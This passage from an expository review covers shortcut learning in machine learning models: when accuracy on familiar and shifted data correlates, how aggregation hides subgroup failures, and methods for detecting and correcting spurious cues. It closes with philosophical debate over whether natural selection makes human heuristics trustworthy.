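These results seem to conflict with a well-known regularity. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated thousands of models on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a different distribution. Models that did better on the first usually did better on the second. After a rescaling that spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, the results lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models on a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for satellite pictures from later years.

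The line held for old and new designs, short and long training, and small and large training sets. This gives developers a reason to expect that a model that does better on familiar data will also do better on other data, although a whole family of models can lose many points of accuracy and still rank in the same order.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, and large differences in skill carried over to the new data. D'Amour and colleagues compared models of equal skill, so the ordinary score could not predict which would do better on new data.

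The line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data can also fit poorly or even reverse its slope. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. For wildlife photographs from new camera traps, the line explained 88.1% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 53.6% among models trained from scratch. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can use to fit them, can be enough to reverse the slope, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data.

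Models that are more accurate on their original test data are usually more accurate on data from other distributions too, and some researchers took this correlation as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers another explanation, that most popular test sets never change the link between cue and label in a way that lowers accuracy. A classifier that recognizes ducks by the water around them will do well on photographs from another country if ducks there also sit on water. The paper recommends looking for real-world events that break these links, such as a pandemic.

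### Failures that an aggregate hides

Even a test set in which some links do break can produce a rising line, if the cases where they break are mixed with enough others. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A beats model B at the hospital that supplied their training data. At a second hospital they read 100 X-rays:

| | 75 patients of one kind | 25 patients of another kind | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
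| Model A | 57 right (76%) | 24 right (96%) | 81 right |
| Model B | 60 right (80%) | 15 right (60%) | 75 right |

Model A is still better overall, but it is worse for three quarters of the patients.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases in standard test sets. Their method has three steps:

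1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and record which of them classify each out-of-distribution example correctly.
2. Fix a subset size and let an optimiser look for the subset on which accuracy is most negatively correlated with accuracy on familiar data.
3. Check the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

For chest X-rays, the models were trained on images from four collections and tested on images from a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on unfamiliar data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60. Subsets with a clear negative correlation could include about half of a set of online comments, but only 6% of PACS, which contains pictures in different artistic styles.

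An optimiser can find odd subsets in any large dataset, so the controls matter. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficult or mislabelled images alone do not explain the negative correlation. That correlation also persisted when the models used for the search had different architectures from those used for the check, although its strength changed.

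According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a model that ranked among the best at one hospital could be among the worst for as many as three quarters of the patients at another. These rankings only compare models with each other, so the model could still be right about most of those patients, just as model A above was right about 76% of its weaker group.

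The subsets are also of limited use to a doctor with a new patient. The search picked images based on where the better models failed, so nobody can tell from the method alone whether a new X-ray belongs to the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues compared the chosen X-rays with the rest and found differences in sex, race, support devices and a category of disease around the lungs. Researchers could define groups by these attributes beforehand and test them on new images. The tissue images had too little recorded information to attempt this.

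### Predicting accuracy without labels

After release, a model often works on unlabelled data. Several methods try to estimate its accuracy from its outputs. One uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of familiar photographs, the threshold is set so that 90% of its answers exceed it. If only 70% exceed it at a new site, the method predicts 70% accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) presents another method. When accuracy before and after a shift follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow a similar line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

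*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting how models perform on out-of-distribution data, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. It scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and true performance, where 1 means the method ranked the models in exactly the right order, and counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7.

| Test set | What changes | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
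|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions such as fog | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Waterbirds | Only the worst group remains | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA | Only the worst group remains | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Only the worst group remains | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods worked on fog but failed on misleading cues, probably because fog makes a network less confident and misleading cues don't. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently label a blond man as not blond, so its average confidence stays high while its accuracy falls. One method had a rank correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds, which means it tended to give higher predictions to models that did worse. Reversing its predictions would fix this, but a user would have to know already that they were backwards.

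Backgrounds also changed in NICO++, but nine methods handled the change. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the pictures look different but the relation between picture and label stays much the same. To check whether small subgroups alone were the problem, they also tested five methods on single categories of PACS, which have no strong misleading cue. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This result supports their explanation, although the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the cue because it uses a different dataset.

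A good prediction from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence about a suspected shortcut. The only method that did well on Waterbirds scored 0.83 there but −0.75 on CheXpert, so an assessor can't choose a method by its Waterbirds score alone.

### Confidence in false answers

Language models have the same problem when they state false facts. Developers often try to catch these errors, called hallucinations, by looking for low confidence or for answers that change when someone repeats the question. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods work when the error follows a strong association.

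Researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. They varied how strongly surnames were linked to attributes, from a strength of 0, where the two were unrelated, to 0.9, where the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time. They then asked the models about people who were not in the training data and tried to detect the made-up answers from the model's confidence, its attention or a probe on its internal values. Some methods worked well at a strength of 0, but most failed at 0.9.

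At a strength of 0.9, a model given only the surname can name the linked city with about 90% confidence and be right about 90% of the time, so its confidence is accurate on average. But its confidence is the same for people who fit the pattern and people who don't, so it doesn't help identify the errors.

Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as the association grew stronger, and models with ten times as many parameters did no better. Wang and colleagues support this with a proof that a simplified kind of learner will use the association and be overconfident about some unseen cases if it generalises at all. Such a learner can easily recognise unfamiliar people if it only memorises its examples, but then it has learned nothing that applies to new cases.

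The researchers couldn't set the strength of an association in existing models, so they approximated it by measuring how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. On factual questions, GPT-5 and three other models gave more confident and consistent answers as this overlap increased. Where overlap was in the highest fifth, most methods for detecting errors in two open models did barely better than guessing. Overlap is an imperfect measure because things that often appear together may also differ from other things in how famous they are. Still, the results fit the controlled experiment. An assessor shouldn't treat a steady, confident answer as a sign that the model isn't following a shortcut.

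### Which wrong rule a model learned

A fall in accuracy after a distribution shift shows that a model is failing, but many rules could produce the same fall. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test whose result also identifies the rule the model is using.

Two models evaluated nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One wrote all its steps into a single text and could read all of it, as reasoning models usually do. The other, a recursive model, started a new text for each subproblem and passed only the answer back. Both had the same six-layer design and learned from the same calculations.

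The full-text model and the recursive model were both nearly perfect on calculations up to the longest length in training. On calculations 25% to 50% longer, the full-text model was right 24.5% of the time and the recursive model 99.3%. This test measures how much accuracy falls on longer calculations, but it doesn't show why the full-text model failed.

The researchers therefore planted a signal in the training data. In one version, a value from a deeply nested step always equalled the final answer, so a model could copy it instead of doing the calculation. The signal was visible to the full-text model but not to the recursive one. In the test data, the signal no longer matched the answer. The researchers recorded both accuracy and the shortcut rate, which is the share of test cases in which the full-text model gave the answer the signal indicated.

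| Planted signal | Full-text model, familiar data | Full-text model, signal broken | Shortcut rate | Recursive model, signal broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a nested step | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum-like combination weighted by position | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

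With the nested value, the full-text model was wrong 93.0% of the time, and nearly all of its wrong answers were the copied value. Random errors would have been spread over the other digits. With the position-weighted signal, at least 15.6% of answers matched neither the signal nor the truth, so the planted rule doesn't fully describe what that model learned.

The shortcut rate is informative only when a task has several possible wrong answers. The signal for odd and even positions has two values, so every wrong answer matches it and the shortcut rate equals the error rate. The same would happen when classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. If a classifier labels a duck on grass a landbird, it may have relied on the grass or misidentified the bill. An assessor could learn more by having the classifier name the species, choosing backgrounds that each suggest a particular species, and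 counting how often the wrong answers match the species suggested by the background.

Selectivity shows whether an answer depends on the right fact, while the shortcut rate tests for a specific alternative rule. To measure the shortcut rate, the assessor needs a candidate rule and has to know which answer that rule gives in each case. In these experiments, the researchers had planted the rule themselves in small models. For a released model, the assessor has to look for candidates in its training data or past errors, and a low rate may only mean that the assessor guessed the wrong rule.

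## Correcting an unreliable heuristic and checking the correction

When a heuristic fails too often for its purpose, a developer can change the training data, the training objective, part of the trained network, or the inputs. Rewording the prompt takes less work, but in the car-wash tests most of the gains from prompts disappeared under paired scoring. The other options differ mainly in what the developer must already know about the cue that the heuristic relies on.

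| Correction | What the developer does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the data | Trains on examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label | Enough examples where the cue misleads, and a way to find them |
| Weighting the worst group | Gives groups with a high loss more weight during training | A group label for every training example |
| Retraining the last layer | Keeps the network's features and fits a new final layer | A small set with equal groups, preferably new to the network |
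| Editing an internal direction | Removes or penalises the part of the activations that carries the cue | Examples with and without the cue, and access to the activations |
| Averaging over edited inputs | Changes the cue in each input and averages the model's answers | The cue's possible values and an accurate way to edit them |

### Changing the data, the weights or the activations

If half of the waterbirds in the training set appear on land and half of the landbirds on water, the background stops predicting the label. Finding enough of these counterexamples is difficult. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found that shortcuts that models learned easily took a smaller share of counterexamples to correct. For some shortcuts that were harder to learn, such as picking a phrase because its words and type match the question, changing the share was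 not enough.

A developer without group labels can try to infer which examples matter. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) train one network to learn whatever is easiest, then a second to learn what the first missed. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, the two networks' losses indicate how hard each picture's background and bird are to learn, and the method uses these losses to choose a subset of the pictures. Ordinary training on a 10% subset raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

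Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, keeps all the data and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. It also needs strong regularisation, because a large network can memorise a small group. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead weights individual examples, partly by whether learning from them also helps on validation examples that follow the true rule. The method was tested only on synthetic tasks with a 3.2-million-parameter model, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

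To edit an internal direction, researchers first find the one along which the cue varies by comparing a network's activations on images with and without the cue. They use images of a single class so that the class doesn't affect the comparison. A method called P-ClArC then moves every image's activations to the same position along that direction, the average for images without the cue. If the activations are two numbers, the cue affects only the first, and the first averages 1 on images without the cue, then (5, 3) becomes (1, 3). A related method, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction. Both methods can damage the core feature if it varies along the same direction as the cue.

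### Retraining the last layer as a remedy and as evidence

An image classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features extracted by earlier layers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the usual way, froze all the earlier layers, and fitted a new last layer on data with groups of equal size. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, reached 91.4%.

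The new layer can only reweight existing features, so a large gain is evidence that the network had learned to recognise the birds but was underusing what it had learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found further evidence by testing ordinary networks, with their original last layers, on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Share of training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
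|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks did about equally well without a misleading background. Some of their ability to recognise birds may have come from pretraining on ImageNet, but Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same with networks trained from scratch on the pictures that join a digit to a vehicle. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new linear classifier on the network's features could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone, but it could not when the digit always matched. Counterexamples that make up even 1% of the original training data can therefore determine whether this correction works later.

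If retraining the last layer fails, the core feature may still be present in earlier layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. Retraining on features selected from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining the last layer helped only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. They varied the balance of each dataset separately while keeping the amount of data constant. Earlier work had suggested that retraining helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the training data. Last-layer retraining reduces the number of counterexamples a developer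 has to find, but the developer still needs some.

The correction can also be partial. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures whose original textures had been replaced. On pictures where shape and texture conflict, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. When a whole network was trained on the same altered pictures, the share was 81.4%.

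### Five methods with very few counterexamples

Developers often discover a shortcut when they have only a handful of counterexamples. Delzer and Bender recreated this situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026. They used five image datasets:

- **Squares:** artificial pictures in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background is the misleading cue.
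- **Smiling:** celebrity faces with a watermark whose opacity predicts whether the person is smiling.
- **Blond:** celebrity faces in which sex predicts hair colour.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue images in which a hospital's colour tint predicts cancer.
- **Follicles:** images of ovarian follicles in which size predicts the stage of growth.

The first four datasets each came in two versions, one with the cue skewed in both classes and one with it skewed in only one class. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each minority group.

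The study compared last-layer retraining, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD makes its own counterexamples. A generator alters a picture until the biased classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher then labels the altered picture. If the teacher gives it the original label, the generator has probably changed only a misleading cue, and CFKD adds the picture to the training set with that label.

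The table gives average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent, for six of the nine versions. Every method except CFKD had the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes skewed | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, both classes skewed | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
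| Blond, both classes skewed | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Camelyon17, both classes skewed | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, one class skewed | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine versions, but it had the advantage of a teacher network, standing in for a human expert, that was trained on balanced data the other methods never received. Sidney Bender also helped develop CFKD. On the second version of Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, for reasons that Delzer and Bender could not identify.

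The comparison also puts last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the researchers retrained the last layer on images already used in training, usually 32 of them. The network typically classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On Follicles, which had 93 images per group, the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly beforehand, and retraining raised the average by about ten points.

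### Why two validation images were not enough

If a group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A corrected network that is right on 40% of a minority group will get both images right 16% of the time. If a developer tries 20 settings with this same accuracy and their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.84²⁰) that at least one gets a perfect score.

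For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images, so validation scores overstated performance on the test images. The risk of overstatement was greatest for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to search. In Follicles, even the smallest group had more than two validation images, but choosing settings was still difficult. The selected P-ClArC model scored 76.6% on the test images, while one that differed only in how it calculated the cue's direction would have scored 81.1%.

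### Averaging answers over edited inputs

Someone who uses a language model but cannot retrain it can still change what it reads. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, present a method for doing this. One of their tasks is to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct when the user has added an opinion. The method has three steps:

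1. Make a copy of the input for each value of the cue, leaving everything else the same. Here the copies end with "I think this solution is correct", "I think this solution is incorrect" or a statement that the user is unsure.
2. Ask the model for the probability that the solution is correct, once for each copy.
3. Take a weighted average of these probabilities.

If the weights don't depend on the user's actual opinion, that opinion no longer affects the result, because the model answers the same set of copies whatever the user wrote.

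Choosing the weights is harder. The best weight for each value is the probability that it would have appeared with this solution in the training data, but different training sets can produce the same model outputs and require different weights. The table shows two invented training sets with only two possible opinions.

| | Training set A | Training set B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions with the opinion "correct" | 90% | 99% |
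| Incorrect solutions with the opinion "correct" | 10% | 55% |
| Model's output for the "correct" copy | 97% | 97% |
| Model's output for the "incorrect" copy | 31% | 31% |
| Best weight on the "correct" copy | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Probability based on the solution alone | 80% | 95% |

Someone who sees only the outputs of 97% and 31% cannot tell whether the answer should be 80% or 95%. Unlabelled test data aren't enough to decide, because the link between opinions and correct solutions may have changed since training.

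Equal weights are a reasonable fallback. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights rank the solutions in the same order as the best weights, although the probabilities may be wrong. In the example, equal weights would give 64%. Another option is to weight each copy by the probability the model assigns to its text. This recovers the best weights if the model learned the texts and the labels from the same data and the edits don't otherwise change a text's probability.

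Three checks that need no labels help to choose between these options. They test whether the cue affects the answers enough to matter, whether nearly all the weight goes to the same value every time, and whether the text probabilities and the answers imply the same link between cue and label. If any check fails, the method uses equal weights.

Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on data in which one value of the cue appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. They reversed these proportions in the test data. In a second task, the models had to distinguish attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the cue. The table gives the AUC averaged over the models.

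| Task and training | No correction | Averaging | Fine-tuning on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on texts and labels | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, trained on labels only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Biographies, trained on texts and labels | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Biographies, trained on labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Biographies, no fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

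Averaging came close to balanced fine-tuning on the biographies. On maths without fine-tuning, it stopped the models from following misleading opinions, but their score of 0.609 was not far above chance. Removing a shortcut doesn't give a model the ability to check a proof. To use the method, someone must also already know the cue and be able to edit it accurately, which is easy for an added sentence but harder for a writing style.

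### How corrections go wrong

Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut may increase its reliance on another, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes as the "Whac-a-Mole" effect. Real data contain several shortcuts, and any set of edits covers only some of them. Gradient starvation may be one reason for the effect. If the model can no longer use the background to lower the loss, the training signal for other cues becomes stronger, and the easiest of these may be another shortcut.

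A correction can also lower accuracy for the groups on which the shortcut worked well. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, from 98.1% to 94.2%, and fine-tuning on SpuriVerse pictures made models worse at ordinary questions. The harm may be greater in medicine. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrained the last layer of a skin cancer classifier. In its training data, a coloured patch stuck to the skin appeared in nearly half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, making false alarms in that group about four times as common. Whether this is an improvement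 depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to perform an unnecessary biopsy.

Finally, a developer can fit the correction to the test. Developers do this when they choose settings using two validation images, and may also do it when they use artificial counterexamples. Because no malignant image had a patch, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant images, both for retraining and for the test. The corrected classifier was right on 98.6% of these images. It may have learned to recognise lesions despite the patch, or it may have learned to detect traces of the pasting, and a test with the same kind of pasting can't distinguish the two. Activation maps also suggested that some features it still used responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one.

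### Repeating the test after a correction

A developer should therefore repeat the test that exposed the heuristic, using new items that were not used to make the correction or choose settings. The car-wash test would need new minimal pairs about other errands, and the bird test would need new photographs from every group, including the common ones, to show whether the correction reduced accuracy on them. If the corrected model passes the old items but fails the new ones, the developer has probably fitted the correction to the old test.

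The model also needs a test on a shift that the correction did not use. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on objects pasted onto randomly chosen photographic backgrounds, then tested it on objects pasted onto paintings. Accuracy improved there too, so the correction was not limited to photographic backgrounds. Accuracy improved only slightly on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where the background is not the main change.

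The developer can check whether the correction has replaced one shortcut with another by measuring the model's reliance on other candidate cues before and after the correction. If a bird classifier stops responding to water but starts responding to the tint of a particular camera, it could still score very well on ducks photographed on grass with that camera.

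## What evolution and childhood vouch for in human heuristics

Even if a corrected model passes every new test, those tests cover only the cases someone thought to sample. Beyond those cases, trust in a heuristic has to rest partly on why it exists. Nobody has tested human judgement on every kind of question people use it for either, and philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether natural selection or childhood gives a reason to trust it anyway.

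### Selection against bad guesses

In his essay *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) gave a well-known reason to trust human induction, the inference from past cases to new ones. Creatures that are persistently wrong in their inductions, he wrote, have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Induction, such as expecting the next red berry to taste like the last, depends on a sense of which things are alike. Quine presumes that natural selection produced this sense, insofar as it fits nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). People revise it as they mature, and science takes it further from its animal origins. For example, a whale looks like a fish, but biologists group it with the mammals.

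Quine's argument establishes a minimum level of reliability for inherited habits. An animal that was wrong about everything would leave no descendants, so the habits that survived must have been good enough on matters of life and death in the places where they evolved. A habit could still survive without usually being right, because some mistakes do almost no harm.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, examines a more ambitious argument, which he pieces together from hints by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It has two premises:

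1. Natural selection favours ways of forming beliefs that generally yield true ones, because true beliefs help an organism cope with its environment.
2. A way of forming beliefs that generally yields true ones is rational.

If both held, evolved creatures, including people, would reason rationally. Stich rejects both.

Stich cites experiments by John Garcia and colleagues against the first premise. Rats consumed something with a distinctive flavour and then received enough radiation to make them ill. They avoided the flavour after a single episode, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats developed no aversion to the cage or to the size of the food pellets. The food was harmless, so the rats' rule of avoiding a flavour that preceded illness was wrong every time in the laboratory. Stich suspects that it is also wrong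 more than half of the time in the wild, because many illnesses come from infections that have nothing to do with food. He had no data on this, but his argument doesn't depend on any, because selection could favour such a rule even if his guess is right. Avoiding a harmless food does a rat little harm, while eating a poisonous one may kill it.

Against the second premise, Stich describes a toad that learns in one trial to avoid a noxious species of millipede but will swallow metal pellets rolled past it until it is too full to leap away from danger. Its rule for choosing food works well on the things that usually move past a toad, but Stich doubts that this makes the rule appropriate for pellets. In the terms used earlier, the rule is highly reliable over one distribution and has zero reliability over another.

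A rat may come to dislike a flavour without concluding anything about its effects, so its aversion may not be a belief. Stich answers that selection could produce cautious inferences the same way it produces cautious aversions. *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection* argues that some of Stich's criticisms of the evolutionary argument fail because they rest on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments, but it raises other objections to that argument. Even if Stich is right about both animals, the examples show only that selection can produce an unreliable rule, not how often it does.

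### Why a useful alarm is usually false

The rat's problem is an example of what psychologists call error management. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, explain that an animal acting on uncertain evidence faces a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. The best balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

Suppose that missing a predator costs 100 units and fleeing for no reason costs 1. If *p* is the probability that a rustle in the grass is a predator, then

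expected cost of ignoring the rustle = 100 × *p*

expected cost of fleeing = 1 × (1 − *p*)

If missing a predator does 100 times as much harm as fleeing needlessly, fleeing is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1%. Take 100 rustles that each have a 5% chance of being a predator. On average, an animal that flees from all of them makes 95 needless flights, for a total harm of 95, while one that ignores them all misses five predators, for a total harm of 500. The alarm is well worth having even though it is false 95% of the time.

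The number of false alarms an animal has in its lifetime depends on how common weak signals are. The table compares four rules on 1,000 invented rustles, 20 of them caused by predators.

| Rule | Predators noticed | False alarms | Overall accuracy | Share of alarms that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | – | 2,000 |
| Flee from loud rustles | 14 | 6 | 98.8% | 70.0% | 606 |
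| Flee from all but the faintest | 19 | 381 | 61.8% | 4.8% | 481 |
| Always flee | 20 | 980 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 980 |

Selection would favour the third rule, although it is right far less often than the second. Predators cause five of the 380 additional rustles that trigger it. That is 1.3%, slightly above the threshold, so fleeing from these rustles is worthwhile.

The third rule is right 4.8% of the time when it raises an alarm and 599 times out of 600 when it doesn't, so its alarms deserve much less trust. The rule also reflects how much harm misses and false alarms did in the environment where it evolved. If the harm from a miss fell to 2 units, fleeing would be worthwhile only when the probability of danger was above one in three, and nearly all of the alarms would be a waste.

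Launonen and Visala, in *Milvian Bridges in Science, Religion, and Theology*, describe a theory that applies this reasoning to people. According to the theory, the human mind is oversensitive to signs of hidden animals or people because overlooking a predator was worse than imagining one. They also mention that there is now some evidence against it. Comparing the harm from each kind of error can show that a bias would have been useful, but experiments are needed to establish that people have it.

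### Two readings of human heuristics

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman looked for the errors that heuristics cause. In an experiment that Stich describes, people made the same mistake as in the Linda problem. They read personality profiles and estimated how likely each person described was to belong to some group. When a profile sounded unlike a lawyer but very like a Republican, participants asked whether the person was a Republican lawyer gave higher estimates than those asked whether the person was a lawyer.

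Tversky and Kahneman explain this with the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how closely the profile resembles each stereotype and then average the two. Suppose the profile has a 10% resemblance to a lawyer and an 80% resemblance to a Republican. The average is 45%, but the probability that the person is both cannot be above 10%. Other researchers found that people judge a whole sequence of events to be more likely than its least likely step. That could distort public judgements about nuclear accidents, which usually require several things to go wrong in turn.

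Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues emphasise how well simple rules can work with little effort. One of his best-known examples is the recognition heuristic. A person who has heard of only one of two foreign cities guesses that it is the larger. This often works because people hear more about large cities. It fails for someone who has heard of Pisa but not of Zhengzhou, which has many times the population.

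Results on the selection task, a puzzle studied by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, support both traditions. In one version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is the vowel and the odd number. Only five people in one group of 128 university students solved a puzzle with this structure. But in an experiment that used envelopes and the rule that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people succeeded. The two puzzles have the same logic, so success depended on what the problem was about.

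The two traditions are largely compatible, because a heuristic can be reliable in everyday cases and unreliable in the cases a psychologist chooses for an experiment. They also apply different standards, accuracy about the world and consistency among probabilities. Someone who judges by resemblance to a stereotype may often identify the lawyer correctly, yet assign probabilities that cannot all be correct.

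Neither tradition shows that a heuristic will keep working in a new setting. Stich cites Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross on people's expectation that causes resemble their effects, so that great events must have great causes. Nisbett and Ross find this expectation in magical remedies and in modern popular explanations of disease and crime. Stich accepts that it may have served hunter-gatherers well, but thinks it has no place in an inquiry into cancer or a reactor failure.

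### When truth explains success

Wilkins and Griffiths propose that an evolutionary origin supports a kind of belief only if the facts those beliefs are about help explain why holding them led to success. They call this link between facts and success a Milvian Bridge, after the battle of 312 AD that Constantine won, according to tradition, because his Christian beliefs were true.

Everyday beliefs about nearby objects meet the condition. An animal that believes there is a drop ahead, and stops, survives because the drop is there. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that religious beliefs do not meet it, because the leading accounts explain how they evolved without referring to whether they are true. Scientific beliefs meet it indirectly. Understanding quantum physics did not help our ancestors survive, but scientists defend their methods with data and arguments that people can check using abilities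 that did evolve to track the truth.

Wilkins and Griffiths also reply to Stich with a comparison to frogs that signal by waving a leg. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured this signal because it is silent or because it works beside noisy streams. It makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured it for working beside streams or for increasing fitness, because working beside streams is how it increased fitness. Wilkins and Griffiths think true belief raises fitness in the same way. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, and they see no basic function other than forming true beliefs that could justify using so much oxygen.

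Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, answer the objection that bacteria do well without beliefs. They reply that most organisms also do well without wings, but a bird with bad wings is in trouble, and so is an animal that acts on false beliefs. They accept that evolved heuristics sacrifice some accuracy for speed, and quote Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett's view that for survival "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

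*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to challenge the idea that selection favours accurate perception. In an invented example, an animal needs a moderate amount of salt, and its senses can send only two signals. If the signals mean "little salt" and "much salt", the animal can't tell a healthy amount from a harmful one. It eats well if they mean "good amount" and "bad amount", but then it can't tell which of two bad foods is saltier. Wilkins and Griffiths could reply that whether an amount is good for this animal is also a fact. Even so, anyone who relied on the animal's senses to compare salt levels would often be misled.

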